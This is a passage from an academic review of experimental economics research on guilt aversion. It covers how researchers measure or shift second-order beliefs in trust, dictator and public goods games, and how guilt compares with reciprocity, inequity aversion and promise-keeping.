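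It's hard to write a normative expectation into a psychological game. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formalism, beliefs are about how people will act and what they are like. The truster's α, the probability she gives to the trustee sharing, is a prediction, so in equilibrium it has to match what he does. The belief that he ought to share is not a prediction, and he can grab every time without proving it wrong, so requiring correct beliefs doesn't determine whether the truster should hold it.

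We could get around this by treating each person's opinion of the right thing to do as a trait, like a favourite colour. Players could then have ordinary beliefs about one another's opinions. But the modeller would have to specify how common each opinion is, and the theory wouldn't explain where the norm came from.

A 2020 model by d'Adda, Dufwenberg, Passarelli and Tabellini starts from players' opinions about what is right in a form of the dictator game. Each player has a view of the right thing to do but also tends to do what others believe is right, especially when those others agree with one another. Players dislike disappointing others by breaking the norm. This motive resembles guilt, except that people are disappointed when a player falls short of what they think is right, rather than what they expected.

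We could apply this idea to the trust mini-game by measuring how far the truster's payoff falls below the 10 she thinks she ought to get. If the trustee loses θ for each unit of that shortfall, grabbing is worth 14 − 10θ to him, so he shares if θ is above 0.4. Under simple guilt, θ would have to be above 0.4/α, which is higher unless she is certain he will share.

To tell the motives apart, an experimenter would have to change people's expectations without changing their opinions of right and wrong, or the reverse. The model also predicts that a trustee will care less about the truster's opinion if other people disagree with it. Simple guilt does not predict this, because it depends only on the truster's own expectation.

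The d'Adda model covers only one kind of game, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg know of few formal models of norms that apply more widely. López-Pérez proposed one in 2008, but it doesn't use psychological game theory. A general theory would have to specify whether a norm prescribes one person's behaviour or everybody's, and whether breaking it becomes easier when others break it too. It might also have to cover punishment. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020) found that punishers may care whether the offender can work out that he is being punished. The punishers' utility then depends on what the offender believes, so taking money from him in secret may not satisfy them.

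## Do people act on what they think others expect? Testing for guilt aversion

If people are guilt-averse, they should be more generous when they think others expect more of them. Researchers therefore test for guilt aversion by looking for a link between second-order beliefs and generosity. The link is easy to find, but showing that the belief causes the generosity is much harder. Charness and Dufwenberg pointed out this problem in their own data in 2006, and economists have argued about it since.

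### Asking people what they think others expect

Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy published the first experiment of this kind in 2000. In their game, the first player either takes a sure amount or leaves a larger sum for the second player, who decides how much of it to give back. Dufwenberg and Gneezy asked first players to guess how much they would get back, asked second players to guess those guesses, and paid both for accuracy. Second players who guessed higher gave back more. Several other researchers found the same pattern in trust games.

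A trustee can only let down a truster who trusted him, and trusters who keep their money are probably more pessimistic than those who hand it over. Researchers therefore have to ask the trustee what he thinks the trusters who handed over their money expected. Paying for accurate answers gives people a reason to think carefully, but it can also distort what they say. A truster who has handed over her money might guess that few trustees share, so that she wins the bonus if she loses her money. Researchers can prevent this by paying for either the game or the guess, picked at random.

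Even if researchers measured second-order beliefs perfectly, they would still face a bigger problem, false consensus. Suppose half of all trustees always share, half always grab, and none cares what the truster expects. If each assumes that other people are somewhat like him, the sharers might think that trusters put the chance of sharing at 60 per cent, and the grabbers might think 40 per cent. A researcher would then find higher second-order beliefs among the trustees who shared, although nobody's choice depended on a belief. Assuming that others are somewhat like oneself needn't be a mistake, because a person's own inclination is evidence about what others would do, and in a one-off experiment it may be the only evidence he has.

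*Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007; journal version 2010) found that in the no-message version of Charness and Dufwenberg's game, trustees who shared reported an average second-order belief of 54 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for those who grabbed. Guilt aversion and false consensus both predict a gap, so we can't tell from it which one is responsible.

One response is to correct for the problem statistically. Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel (2010), in *Measuring the willingness to pay to avoid guilt*, estimated how much money people would give up to avoid letting another player down. Allowing for the possibility that people who are more prone to guilt also hold different beliefs halved their estimate from stated beliefs. But this correction relies on a model of how guilt and beliefs are related, and an experiment that separates them would be more convincing.

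### Telling people what others expect

Ellingsen and colleagues separated the effect of recipients' expectations from givers' own inclination to share by showing each giver their recipient's guess about how much the giver would share. Because the researchers paired people at random, givers who were inclined to share were no more likely to see a high guess than those inclined to keep the money. Recipients did not know that givers would see their guesses. If they had, some would have exaggerated them to make the giver feel guilty.

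They ran three experiments with students in Sweden and Norway. In the first, a dictator divided 120 Swedish kronor, worth about $15, after seeing the recipient's guess of how much dictators give on average. In the second, a truster could send 50 Norwegian kroner, which the experimenters multiplied by five, and the trustee chose how much of the 250 to return. The third copied Charness and Dufwenberg's noisy version of the trust mini-game, in which bad luck can also leave the truster with nothing. The trustee saw the truster's guess of the percentage of trustees who would share.

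| Game | Pairs | Average guess | What givers did | Correlation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | 32% of the money | Gave 24% | −0.075 | −0.28 to 0.14 |
| Trust game with a choice of returns | 88 | 41% of the money | Returned 43% | 0.085 | −0.13 to 0.29 |
| Noisy trust mini-game | 44 | 43% will share | 61% shared | −0.071 | −0.36 to 0.23 |

The correlation is between the guess and what the giver did after seeing it. The last column gives the range of true correlations consistent with each result, calculated using a standard formula from the correlation and the number of pairs.

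None of the correlations is distinguishable from zero. In the third experiment, trustees who shared had seen an average guess of 42 per cent, and those who grabbed had seen 46 per cent, so the gap was in the opposite direction from the one in 2006. The results didn't depend on a few unusual people. In the dictator game, for instance, the correlation stayed near zero when Ellingsen and colleagues left out the 29 dictators who gave nothing. They concluded that any guilt aversion among Scandinavian students is small, and that false consensus may have produced the earlier findings.

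Each experiment is too small to rule out a modest effect. But if we treat all three as measuring the same thing and pool them, the range narrows to about −0.14 to 0.13, which suggests that guilt is not a major influence on the average person in these games.

However, guilt must be strong to change what people do in these games. A dictator who gives away a krona loses a krona, as in the tipping example, so guilt makes him give only if his θ is above 1. The same is true of returning money in the second experiment. In the noisy trust mini-game, a θ just above 0.48 is enough if the truster is certain that the trustee will share, but a trustee who sees the average guess of 43 per cent needs a θ of about 1.1. Someone fairly prone to guilt could therefore still ignore most of the guesses that these givers saw.

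In *Is mistrust self-fulfilling?*, Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2009) also disclosed real guesses, and they did find an effect. A sender could keep $50 or send it, in which case the receiver got $150 and could return any amount. Business students at Northwestern University first decided as senders, then predicted what their receiver would return, and then decided as receivers. For a final round, the researchers picked senders who had predicted either less than $10 or more than $70, and told each of 52 receivers what their new sender had predicted.

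| | Sender predicted under $10 | Sender predicted over $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers | 24 | 28 |
| Average return before seeing the prediction | $53.75 | $52.14 |
| Average return after seeing it | $40.63 | $58.29 |
| Returned less than before | 54% | 11% |
| Returned the same | 33% | 61% |
| Returned more than before | 13% | 28% |

Receivers returned less after a low prediction and more after a high one, but only the fall was statistically significant. They had less room to increase what they returned, since only 4 per cent returned more than $75, half the money. Reciprocity would have led receivers to return more after a low prediction, not less.

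### Why the two experiments disagree

Showing people a guess changes their beliefs only if they think the guess is sincere. Ellingsen and colleagues told givers that the recipients hadn't known anyone would see their guesses. Reuben and colleagues object that this draws attention to the secrecy, so givers may wonder whether the recipients suspected something. Givers who learn that the researchers withheld information from the recipients may also suspect that the researchers are misleading them.

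In the Northwestern experiment, each receiver had made the same prediction earlier, without knowing how it would be used, and so had little reason to think that other people's predictions were insincere. Senders also had a strong incentive to be accurate, because they could earn up to $75 for their prediction and lost a dollar for each dollar they were wrong. Even a sender who foresaw that her receiver would see her prediction would gain by exaggerating it only if the receiver returned more than one extra dollar for each extra dollar she claimed to expect.

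Reuben and colleagues acknowledge that neither design can guarantee that senders are honest or that receivers believe them. Receivers who don't believe the guess ignore it, so disbelief can hide guilt aversion but not produce false evidence of it. Doubts about sincerity therefore weaken the Scandinavian result more than the American one.

The American design also has problems. Receivers who answer the same question twice, with one new piece of information in between, may conclude that the researchers want them to use it. Only 30 per cent of those who changed their return gave back exactly the amount predicted, so most weren't just copying the prediction, but they could still have been trying to do what they thought the researchers wanted. The receiver also learns from a prediction what another student thinks is normal, so a receiver who wants to do the normal thing would adjust in the same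 direction even if they didn't mind disappointing people. In later dictator experiments, givers who were told both what the recipient expected and how other givers behaved responded to both, but more strongly to how other givers behaved.

Ellingsen and colleagues compared different people who had seen different guesses, so they couldn't tell whether opposite reactions were cancelling out. For example, if three of ten trustees share only when the truster expects a lot, three share only when she expects little, and four ignore her expectations, the average stays the same whatever she expects, even though six of the ten care about her expectations. Reuben and colleagues compared each receiver with himself, so they could see both reactions. After a low prediction, 13 per cent of receivers returned more, possibly because they were touched by the sender's generosity or wanted to surprise her. More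 than four times as many returned less. Both figures are probably too high, because some people would have changed their answer the second time anyway.

### Changing expectations through the rules

Researchers can also change second-order beliefs by changing something about the game that both players know, without asking anyone to report or disclose a belief. Khalmetski (2016), in *Testing guilt aversion with an exogenous shift in beliefs*, used a game in which a sender can lie to a receiver for money. The sender knows how much he would gain by lying, but the receiver knows only how likely each possible gain is.

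Suppose a sender would gain 4 by lying. If the receiver knows that most senders would gain only 1, she will probably expect honesty and a good payoff, but if most would gain 8, she will be wary. The sender can work this out, so he has more to feel guilty about in the first case, even though his gain is the same. Khalmetski varied the probabilities of the different gains between groups and compared senders with the same gain.

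Senders lied significantly less when receivers had reason to expect more, but only when the gain from lying was moderate. This is consistent with the simple guilt model. A sender lies if his gain is greater than θ times the disappointment he would cause, so raising the receiver's expectations changes his mind only if the two were already close. When the gain is very small or very large, few senders are in that position. But we can't tell from the model in advance which gains count as moderate, because that depends on how θ varies in the population.

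This method involves no secrets, and it avoids false consensus because a sender's inclination to lie can't affect which group he is in. But changing the probabilities changes how many people lie as well as what receivers expect, so senders who wanted to behave like others would also lie less in the more trusting group. The experiment by Abeler and colleagues described earlier counts against this explanation, because shifting people's beliefs about how much others lied had no significant effect on their own lying. However, the people who lied in that experiment deceived only the experimenter.

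In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) shifted beliefs in a trust mini-game by making the players' starting endowments more unequal. Trustees' average second-order belief fell from 35 to 20 per cent, and the proportion who shared fell from 44 to 20 per cent, as guilt aversion predicts. But unequal endowments may also change what trustees consider fair. If that made them less willing to share, they might well have expected the trusters to realise it, which would have lowered their second-order beliefs.

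### Asking for a choice at every possible expectation

Researchers can use a menu to vary the belief while keeping the person the same. The trustee says what he would do if the truster put the chance of sharing at 0 per cent, 25 per cent, and so on up to 100. The researcher then carries out the choice that matches the truster's actual guess, so any of the trustee's answers could determine what both players earn.

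The researcher can use the answers to estimate θ for each trustee. In the trust mini-game, guilt makes the trustee share if α is above 0.4/θ. If he grabs at 50 per cent and shares at 75 per cent, his θ must be between about 0.53 and 0.8. False consensus can't explain the switch, because the same person is choosing in both cases. The menu also shows which trustees react in the opposite direction.

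The menu itself may create the effect it measures. Someone who answers the same question five times, with only the truster's expectation changing, may decide that a sensible person would give different answers. *A note on testing guilt aversion* (Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens, 2017) compares three procedures in two experiments to see whether the method matters. Some participants reported their second-order beliefs, others saw their partner's actual guess, and others were given a menu.

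Asking and the menu gave results similar in size and direction, but showing people the guess gave very different results when the guess was low. When the partner expected nothing, people shown the guess were between 43 and 65 percentage points more likely to choose the kind action than under the other two procedures. This flattens the relationship between expectations and behaviour, and could explain why Ellingsen and colleagues found no relationship at all. It isn't clear why people are so kind then. They may not believe that anyone really expects nothing, or a real person's pessimism may affect them more than a hypothetical guess.

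Asking and the menu give similar results, which is encouraging because the two procedures have different faults. False consensus can inflate the result from asking, while the menu may lead participants to think that expectations ought to matter. Both faults could have inflated the results by the same amount, though that would be something of a coincidence.

In *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games*, Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval (2023) added a third player, who makes no choices, to the trust mini-game. Trustees could make their choice depend on what one of the other two players expected. In some versions, that player had no money at stake in the trustee's decision, so under the 2007 theory the trustee couldn't let them down. Yet the proportion of trustees who behaved as if they were guilt-averse did not differ significantly between versions. A sceptic might use this result against menus.

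Attanasi and colleagues conclude that people want to do what others expect of them, even when a third person's money is at stake. That would make guilt a broader motive than the theory assumes, and closer to what psychologists mean by guilt. But participants would have behaved the same way if they thought they were supposed to respond to whatever number the menu contained.

Some evidence from outside the games suggests that players are avoiding guilt rather than trying to please the researchers. *Guilt Aversion in Economics and Psychology* (2019) reports that the guilt sensitivity economists measure in trust and dictator games correlates well with scores on the TOSCA-3, a questionnaire psychologists use to measure proneness to guilt. We would have less reason to expect this correlation if players only wanted to please the researchers. The evidence isn't conclusive, since guilt-prone people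 may also be particularly anxious to please.

### How large is the effect?

In the experiment with the third player, 26 per cent of trustees were guilt-averse. About half as many showed some other unselfish response to beliefs, and fewer than 5 per cent were inequity-averse. Most of the remaining trustees presumably cared mainly about money.

These figures may be compatible with the near-zero correlations that Ellingsen and colleagues found. Suppose 26 per cent of trustees share only with confident trusters, 13 per cent share only with pessimistic ones, and the rest ignore expectations. If half of the trusters were very confident and half very pessimistic, trustees would share with the confident ones 13 percentage points more often, and the correlation between expectations and sharing would be about 0.13. It would be lower if many trusters' guesses fell in between. The pooled Scandinavian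 data are consistent with a correlation of up to about 0.13. A motive that influences a quarter of people could therefore produce almost no correlation in a comparison between strangers, particularly if some of the others react in the opposite direction.

The effect also depends on how much money is involved. Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens (2017), in *Heterogeneous guilt sensitivities and incentive effects*, estimated guilt sensitivity at several stakes and found that it varied with them for 60 per cent of participants. The average θ in this group was above zero at every stake but fell as the stakes rose, so no single value of θ can summarise the effect. An estimate from a game played for a few dollars probably overstates how much guilt would influence the same people playing for a month's wages.

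*A survey of belief-based guilt aversion in trust and dictator games* (Cartwright, 2019) reviews the evidence from the two games that researchers have used most. By the count of Attanasi and colleagues, these games account for 77 per cent of published experiments on guilt aversion that use psychological game theory. Cartwright concluded that the results are consistent with guilt aversion, but that it is difficult to distinguish from a model in which people follow a norm they have internalised. Someone who has internalised the rule that one should repay trust will repay it, and will probably also think that trusters expect him to. Experiments that only ask for beliefs can't distinguish him from a guilt-averse trustee. Experiments that use menus or shift expectations can, provided that he follows the rule whatever the truster expects. If he treats her expectation as a clue to what the rule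 requires, he will respond to it as well.

Nobody seems to have published a pooled estimate of how strongly people respond to others' expectations. The closest is *The association between guilt and prosocial behavior* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2019), a psychology meta-analysis of 92 samples with more than 17,000 participants. People prone to guilt were moderately more helpful and generous than others. Making people feel guilty also made them slightly more generous, mostly towards the person they had wronged. The simple guilt model leaves out this urge to make amends.

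*Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (2025) reports a much larger experiment that compared guilt with shame. In it, 7,978 people played dictator games in which the researchers varied what givers knew about the consequences of their decisions and whether strangers could observe them. People were more generous when they received the information than when they could avoid it, and guilt-prone people responded to it more. Being observed by strangers made almost no difference. But the researchers did not vary what recipients expected, and a giver who cared only about how much money the recipient ended up with would also have responded to the information.

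## Which expectations count, for whom, and how much

Opposite reactions to expectations can offset each other in an average, even if they come from the same person. Someone may meet modest expectations but resent large ones.

### Expectations that ask too much

In a dictator experiment in Innsbruck, 108 students each had €16 to divide and stated what they would give for every amount the recipient might expect, from nothing to the full €16. The average gift rose with the recipient's expectation, peaked at €3.75 when the recipient expected half the money, and then fell. Over the whole range, the correlation between expectation and gift was −0.01, so testing only for a steady rise would have suggested that dictators ignore expectations. Attanasi and colleagues cite two other experiments with the same humped pattern.

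The hump in the average was shallow, and its downward side was only marginally significant. The individual menus show much clearer patterns.

| As the recipient expected more, the dictator | Dictators |
|---|---|
| Gave nothing (or almost nothing) throughout | 15 |
| Gave the same positive amount throughout | 7 |
| Gave more | 19 |
| Gave less | 22 |
| Gave more up to a point, then less | 22 |
| Followed no clear pattern | 23 |

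Battigalli's modified version of guilt, in which only legitimate expectations count, explains part of the hump. Let E be what the other player expected and L the most that she could legitimately expect. The giver then maximises

own payoff − θ · max(min(E, L) − what she got, 0).

A dictator with θ above 1 and a limit of €8 matches every expectation up to €8 and gives €8 to anybody who expects more, so his giving never falls. For it to fall, he would have to stop caring about people who expect too much, or want to punish them. The researchers in Innsbruck suspected punishment but said they couldn't be sure. People also seem to disagree about what is excessive. Of the 22 dictators whose giving rose and then fell, half gave most when the recipient expected within a euro of an equal split, and the other half gave most at a lower expectation.

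In the trust mini-game, the truster can't expect more than 10, an equal split, so a limit of 10 makes no difference to the trustee. But he might set a lower limit. If he thinks she has a claim only to the 5 she gave up, grabbing is worth at least 14 − 5θ to him, so he needs a θ above 0.8 to share, even if she is certain of getting 10. Without the limit, a θ above 0.4 would be enough if she were certain.

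This could explain a puzzle in Charness and Dufwenberg's 2006 data, where trustees were less trustworthy when the truster gave up 7 than when she gave up 5. A truster who gives up more must expect more, so a guilt-averse trustee who thinks this through should be more willing to share with her. Perhaps trustees felt that she was asking too much, since they had to give up 4 so that she could gain 3 instead of 5. But reciprocity explains the result equally well. If the trustee would have received 7 instead of 5 without being trusted, trusting him is less of a favour, and its kindness falls from 4.5 − 2α to 3.5 − 2α.

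### Wanting to exceed expectations

Some people give less when the recipient expects more because they enjoy surprising people, and it is cheaper to surprise someone who expects little. Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner added this motive to the guilt model in 2015. In a simple version, the giver maximises

own payoff − θ · (how far he falls short of what she expected) + s · (how far he exceeds it),

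where s is his sensitivity to pleasant surprises, and each bracket counts as zero if it is negative.

If he knew what she expected, an extra euro would be worth θ to him below that amount and s above it. Usually he is unsure, so its value is between the two. Suppose θ is 1.2 and s is 0.4, and he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she expects more than he is already giving. The next euro is worth 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.64. If he learns that she expects more, and the chance rises to 70 per cent, the euro is worth 0.96, so he is more inclined to give it. If the two sensitivities were swapped, the same news would lower the value from 0.96 to 0.64, and high expectations would make him less generous.

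If θ and s are equal, the two terms combine into θ times the difference between what she got and what she expected. He can't change what she expected, so he behaves like an altruist, and his choices on a menu would not vary with her expectations, even though he might hate to disappoint people. A flat response is therefore weak evidence that someone feels no guilt.

Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2016) report in *Public goods games and psychological utility* that the 2015 study found no significant correlation between expectations and gifts across all dictators. Among those who responded significantly to expectations, about 70 per cent gave more when the recipient expected more and about 30 per cent gave less. They say the two groups cancelled each other out. That would require the smaller group to have reacted more than twice as strongly as the larger one, or the remaining dictators to have also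 tended to give less as expectations rose. The model also does not easily explain the Innsbruck humps, because it predicts that each person's giving moves in only one direction as expectations rise.

Dhami and colleagues tested the model in a two-player public goods game, where each token a player puts into a common pot benefits both players but returns less than a token to the contributor. They gave 222 students in Qingdao, China, 20 tokens each and asked how much they would contribute for each of the 21 guesses their partner could make about their contribution. Among the students whose contributions responded significantly to the guess, 95 per cent contributed more when the partner expected more, by an average of 0.74 tokens for each token expected. Across all students, the correlation between guess and contribution was 0.47 when only one player learned the other's guess, and 0.43 when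 both did and knew it.

These numbers probably overstate the effect of guilt. A partner who expects a large contribution may well be planning to make one, so a player who likes to match his partner's contribution would respond to her guess without feeling any guilt. The model used by Dhami and colleagues rules this out by assumption, since each player's best contribution in it doesn't depend on what the other contributes. In a dictator game, the recipient makes no contribution for the dictator to match, and the response to expectations is much weaker.

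At least 30 per cent of the Qingdao students also contributed a different amount when the partner knew that they had seen her guess. In the model, this means that they cared about what she would think they intended, as well as how she would feel. Some contributed more and others less, and the average contribution didn't change significantly.

### Guilt-averse and reciprocal people in one sample

Reciprocity may also explain opposite reactions, because a truster who is confident of a return is doing the trustee less of a favour. Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2016), in *Guilt-Averse or Reciprocal?*, looked for guilt-averse and reciprocal trustees in one sample of Australian students.

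In their game, both players start with $10 and the truster can send $3, which the experimenters multiply by five. Chance then decides whether the trustee can return anything. Everyone knew the probability that the trustee could, which was 50, 70 or 90 per cent, and each of the 70 trustees chose a return for all three. The less likely the trustee is to get that choice, the less the truster should expect back. Neutral observers' guesses implied that trusters could expect $1.86, $2.78 and $3.67 on average in the three versions.

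The trustees returned an average of $3.30, $3.60 and $3.60. After setting aside 19 who returned nothing or almost nothing, Engler and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the rest into types. It classified 46 per cent as guilt-averse, 27 per cent as reciprocal and 29 per cent as altruists who ignored the probability. (The three estimates don't add up exactly to 100.)

The reactions were small, although the proportions look like strong support for the idea. When the probability rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the truster's expected return rose by $1.81. By the model's estimates, the guilt-averse type returned 28 cents more and the reciprocal type returned 96 cents less. A second analysis could not reject the possibility that everyone responded to the probability in the same way. Engler and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that two groups were cancelling each other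 out.

The experiment is a fair test of the general idea but an awkward one for simple guilt. A trustee who gets to choose knows that the truster has been lucky. Suppose the chance of his getting to choose was 90 per cent. Even if he would certainly return all $15, she could expect only $13.50, so guilt gives him no reason to return more than that. But if he returns at most $13.50, she can expect only $12.15, and so on down to zero. Engler and colleagues show that simple guilt therefore predicts no returns in any of the three versions. Since trustees returned more than $3 on average, either they didn't reason this way or they had other motives. Engler and colleagues suggest that a trustee ought to feel guilty if he sends back less than she expected *him* to send, whatever the chance that he would get to choose.

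### Two motives in one person

That analysis gave each trustee a single type, but a person can be both guilt-averse and reciprocal. Attanasi and colleagues allowed for this in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which some trusters saw their trustee's answers to a questionnaire. The 320 students at Bocconi University in Milan played a trust mini-game in which keeping gave each player €1, sharing gave each €2, and grabbing gave the trustee €4 and the truster nothing.

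The questionnaire asked the trustee to imagine that he had grabbed the €4 and could now give some of it back. He wrote down an amount for each of eleven levels of confidence that the truster might have had in him, from 0 to 100 per cent. Guilt makes these amounts rise with her confidence, and reciprocity makes them fall. From the answers, Attanasi and colleagues estimated each trustee's guilt sensitivity, G, and his reciprocity sensitivity, R. In their model, he shares if

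Gβ² + R(3 − 2β) > 0.51,

where β is how confident he thinks she was that he would share, and 0.51 is the utility he gets from having €4 instead of €2. Take a trustee with a G of 0.4 and an R of 0.18.

| β | Guilt | Reciprocity | Total | He |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | shares |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.46 | grabs |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.58 | shares |

A trustee motivated by both reciprocity and guilt aversion may share with a truster who expects nothing, because trusting him was very kind, and with one who is sure he will share, because he would hate to let her down. He may keep the money only when the truster is half confident. Comparing only low and high expectations would then miss the effect of beliefs on his behavior.

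The model also predicts that it matters whether the truster has seen the trustee's answers. Consider a trustee with a G of 0.6 and no reciprocity, who shares only if β is above 0.92. A truster who has read his answers can work out that he would share if she were sure of him. They may then settle on that outcome, in which case β is 1 and he shares. A stranger who hasn't read them is rarely so sure, so he would probably grab from her. If he cared only about how the money was divided, he would make the same choice in both cases.

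Guilt was the most common motive, and trustees with a high G did share less often when the trusters hadn't seen their answers. This supports a motive that depends on beliefs, but trustees may also share more because they want to live up to answers their partner has read. They don't seem to have exaggerated their generosity in those answers, since they answered similarly whether or not a truster would see them. They also didn't yet know that they would play again with the person who read them.

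### Guilt towards someone with nothing at stake

Two-player games can't show whether the trustee owes anything to someone who doesn't stand to gain from his choice. Attanasi and colleagues addressed this question in Lyon with the three-player games mentioned earlier. The first mover starts with 170 units, the trustee with 100 and a bystander with 30, and ten units are worth €1. The first mover decides whether to give the trustee 25 units. The trustee either passes on all 25 or keeps 20 and passes on 5, and whatever he passes on doubles.

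The 25 units come from the first mover in some versions and from the bystander in others, and either of them may receive what the trustee passes on, which makes four games. In each, the trustee used a menu that showed the possible expectations of either the first mover or the bystander. The person whose expectations he saw might therefore have supplied the money, be due to receive it, both, or neither.

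Attanasi and colleagues expected trustees to feel guilty towards the person who had supplied the money and the person due to receive it, and most guilty towards someone in both roles. But 21 per cent of trustees in one game and 24 per cent in another passed on all the money only if the expectation of someone with nothing at stake was high enough.

Perhaps these trustees were using one person's expectation as a clue to the other's. To test this, Attanasi and colleagues ran a second experiment with 150 participants, in which the trustee also saw the true expectation of the person due to receive the money. Between 24 and 30 per cent still responded to the other person's expectations, which wasn't significantly different from the first experiment.

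If guilt doesn't depend on who receives the money, as Attanasi and colleagues conclude, a trustee in the trust mini-game could feel guilty towards an onlooker who expected him to share. Guilt would then resemble the wish to satisfy an audience. But the experiment had only 96 trustees, and confirming even the clearest differences between the games would have taken several hundred, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in how much guilt people feel.

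### What an average θ means

Attanasi and colleagues also estimated θ from the Lyon data, using a method from Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel's work on the willingness to pay to avoid guilt. The method assumes that everyone has the same θ but sometimes makes mistakes. By their estimate, the average trustee would pay 0.31 units to avoid disappointing somebody by one unit. Leaving out trustees whose choices fitted neither selfishness nor guilt raised the estimate to 0.41. Across the eight combinations of game and menu, the estimate ranged from 0.06 to 0.48. The lowest value came from a game in which unusually many trustees passed on less when the other person expected more.

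An average like this can be misleading. Passing on everything costs the trustee 20 units and gives the recipient 40 more, so he needs a θ above 0.5 to do it, even when the recipient is sure that he will. If everyone had a θ of 0.31, trustees would pass on everything only by mistake. If 26 per cent had a θ of 1.2 and the rest had none, the average would also be 0.31, but about a quarter of trustees would respond to expectations, which is close to what the actual trustees did. The two populations would also behave very differently in the trust mini-game, where a trustee needs a θ of at least 0.4. Predicting behaviour therefore requires knowing how θ varies between people.

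The estimate also leaves out inequity aversion, because the players' payoffs in these games move together and the two motives can't be separated in the data. Inequity aversion does seem to have played a part, since trustees were more often entirely selfish when the money would go to the first mover, who was already the richest, than when it would go to the bystander, who was the poorest.

### Guilt against inequity aversion

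Stringhi designed the experiment with unequal endowments, mentioned earlier, so that guilt aversion and inequity aversion would make opposite predictions. Both versions give the trustee the same payoffs, but in one the truster starts with twice as much and gets twice as much if the trustee shares.

| What happens | Equal start (truster, trustee) | Unequal start (truster, trustee) |
|---|---|---|
| Truster keeps | 4, 4 | 8, 4 |
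| Truster trusts, trustee shares | 8, 8 | 16, 8 |
| Truster trusts, trustee grabs | 0, 11 | 0, 11 |

Grabbing earns the trustee 3 more than sharing in both versions, but with an unequal start the truster has twice as much to lose, so his guilt is twice as large for any given β. Suppose he infers from her trust that she thought sharing at least as likely as not. The θ above which he shares is then between 0.375 and 0.75 with an equal start and between 0.19 and 0.375 with an unequal one, depending on how confident he thinks she was. For any beliefs consistent with that inference, guilt-averse trustees should therefore share at least as often with the richer truster, and trusters who foresee this should trust at least as often when the start is unequal.

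For an inequity-averse trustee, h is again the utility he loses for each unit by which he is ahead, and d is now the utility he loses for each unit by which he is behind. With an equal start, he shares if 11h is above 3, so h must be above 0.27. With an unequal start, sharing leaves him 8 behind, so he shares only if 11h is above 3 + 8d. Economists usually assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that h is below 1. Then 11h − 8d is always below 3, so no inequity-averse trustee should share after an unequal start.

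In Stringhi's experiment, 128 students played eight rounds with a different partner each time. Sharing was less than half as common with an unequal start, and trusting fell from 34.4 to 14.1 per cent. Altruism and reciprocity can't explain this any better than guilt can, because sharing costs the trustee the same and gives the truster twice as much. Of these motives, only inequity aversion predicts the fall.

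The trustees' second-order beliefs fell as well, but not enough to offset the higher stakes. With an equal start, the average trustee thought the truster expected 35 per cent of 8, or 2.8. With an unequal start, he thought she expected 20 per cent of 16, or 3.2. Grabbing would therefore have disappointed her slightly more with the unequal start, even though trustees shared less than half as often in that version.

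The result is strong evidence against simple guilt as the main motive in this game, but much weaker evidence that people don't feel guilt. One in five trustees still shared with a truster who would end up with twice as much as they did, which inequity aversion can't explain. A trustee can also dislike both disappointing the truster and ending up with less than the truster, and Stringhi's design shows only which dislike is stronger when the two conflict.

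Guilt can also account for the fall if only legitimate hopes count. Suppose the trustee thinks the truster has no claim to more than the 8 he would keep, and ignores any hopes beyond that. Given the average beliefs, the disappointment he cares about is then 2.8 with an equal start but only 1.6 with an unequal one. His guilt falls by more than 40 per cent, and he is less likely to share. But this version of guilt needs a standard of fairness to determine which hopes are legitimate, so it relies on much of the rival explanation.

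Stringhi also classified the trustees individually. Nine of the 64 behaved like inequity-averse players and only one like a guilt-averse player, a far smaller share than the 26 per cent in Lyon. But the Lyon experiment kept the payoffs within each game fixed and varied the expectation on the menu, whereas Stringhi changed the truster's payoffs and let expectations adjust. Giving trustees a menu of expectations in both of Stringhi's versions would show whether those who respond to a truster's expectations when she is their equal stop doing so when she is richer.

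## Promises, requests and lies: statements that change expectations

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed what trustees thought the truster expected. A trustee can also change the truster's expectations by promising to share. In the trust mini-game the promise is not binding, because he can still grab and receive 14. If both players cared only about money, she would ignore the promise and keep her 5.

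With simple guilt, a promise can change what the trustee does. Suppose his θ is 0.6 and the truster puts the chance of sharing at 40 per cent, so she plans to keep rather than trust him. If she trusted him anyway, grabbing would be worth 14 − 0.6 × 4 = 11.6 to him, and he would grab. Suppose he then promises to share, and she raises her estimate to 80 per cent. If he knows this, grabbing is worth only 14 − 0.6 × 8 = 9.2 to him, less than the 10 he gets by sharing. She trusts him, he keeps his promise, and each of them gets 10 instead of 5.

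This works only if she believes him and he knows that she does. A trustee with θ below 0.4 would grab even if the truster were certain he would share, and he has good reason to make the same promise, so she can't tell from the promise which kind of trustee she is facing. But promises can increase sharing even if every trustee makes one, because they change what the guilt-prone trustees think she expects.

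Inequity aversion predicts no effect, because a promise doesn't change the material payoffs. Reciprocity predicts the wrong effect, because trusting him is less of a favour once she believes the promise. But a dislike of breaking one's word predicts the same behaviour as guilt, and economists have put much effort since 2006 into separating the two explanations.

### What happened when trustees could write to trusters

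Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, used the noisy version of the mini-game, in which sharing gives the truster 12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise. The instructions called trusting "In" and sharing "Roll", because a die decided whether the truster got her 12. In some sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, the trustee could write anything he liked on a sheet of paper, which the experimenters took to the truster before she chose. They preferred written notes to conversation because people who meet face to face influence each other in ways an experimenter can't control.

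Each trustee then chose without knowing whether the truster had trusted him. Afterwards, trusters guessed what proportion of trustees had shared, and trustees guessed the average guess made by the trusters who had trusted. A guess within five percentage points earned $5. In some other sessions the truster wrote the note, and in others each player got 7 instead of 5 if the truster did not trust.

| Keeping pays | Who could write | Pairs | Trusted | Shared | Did both |
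|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nobody | 45 | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| 5 | Trustee | 42 | 74% | 67% | 50% |
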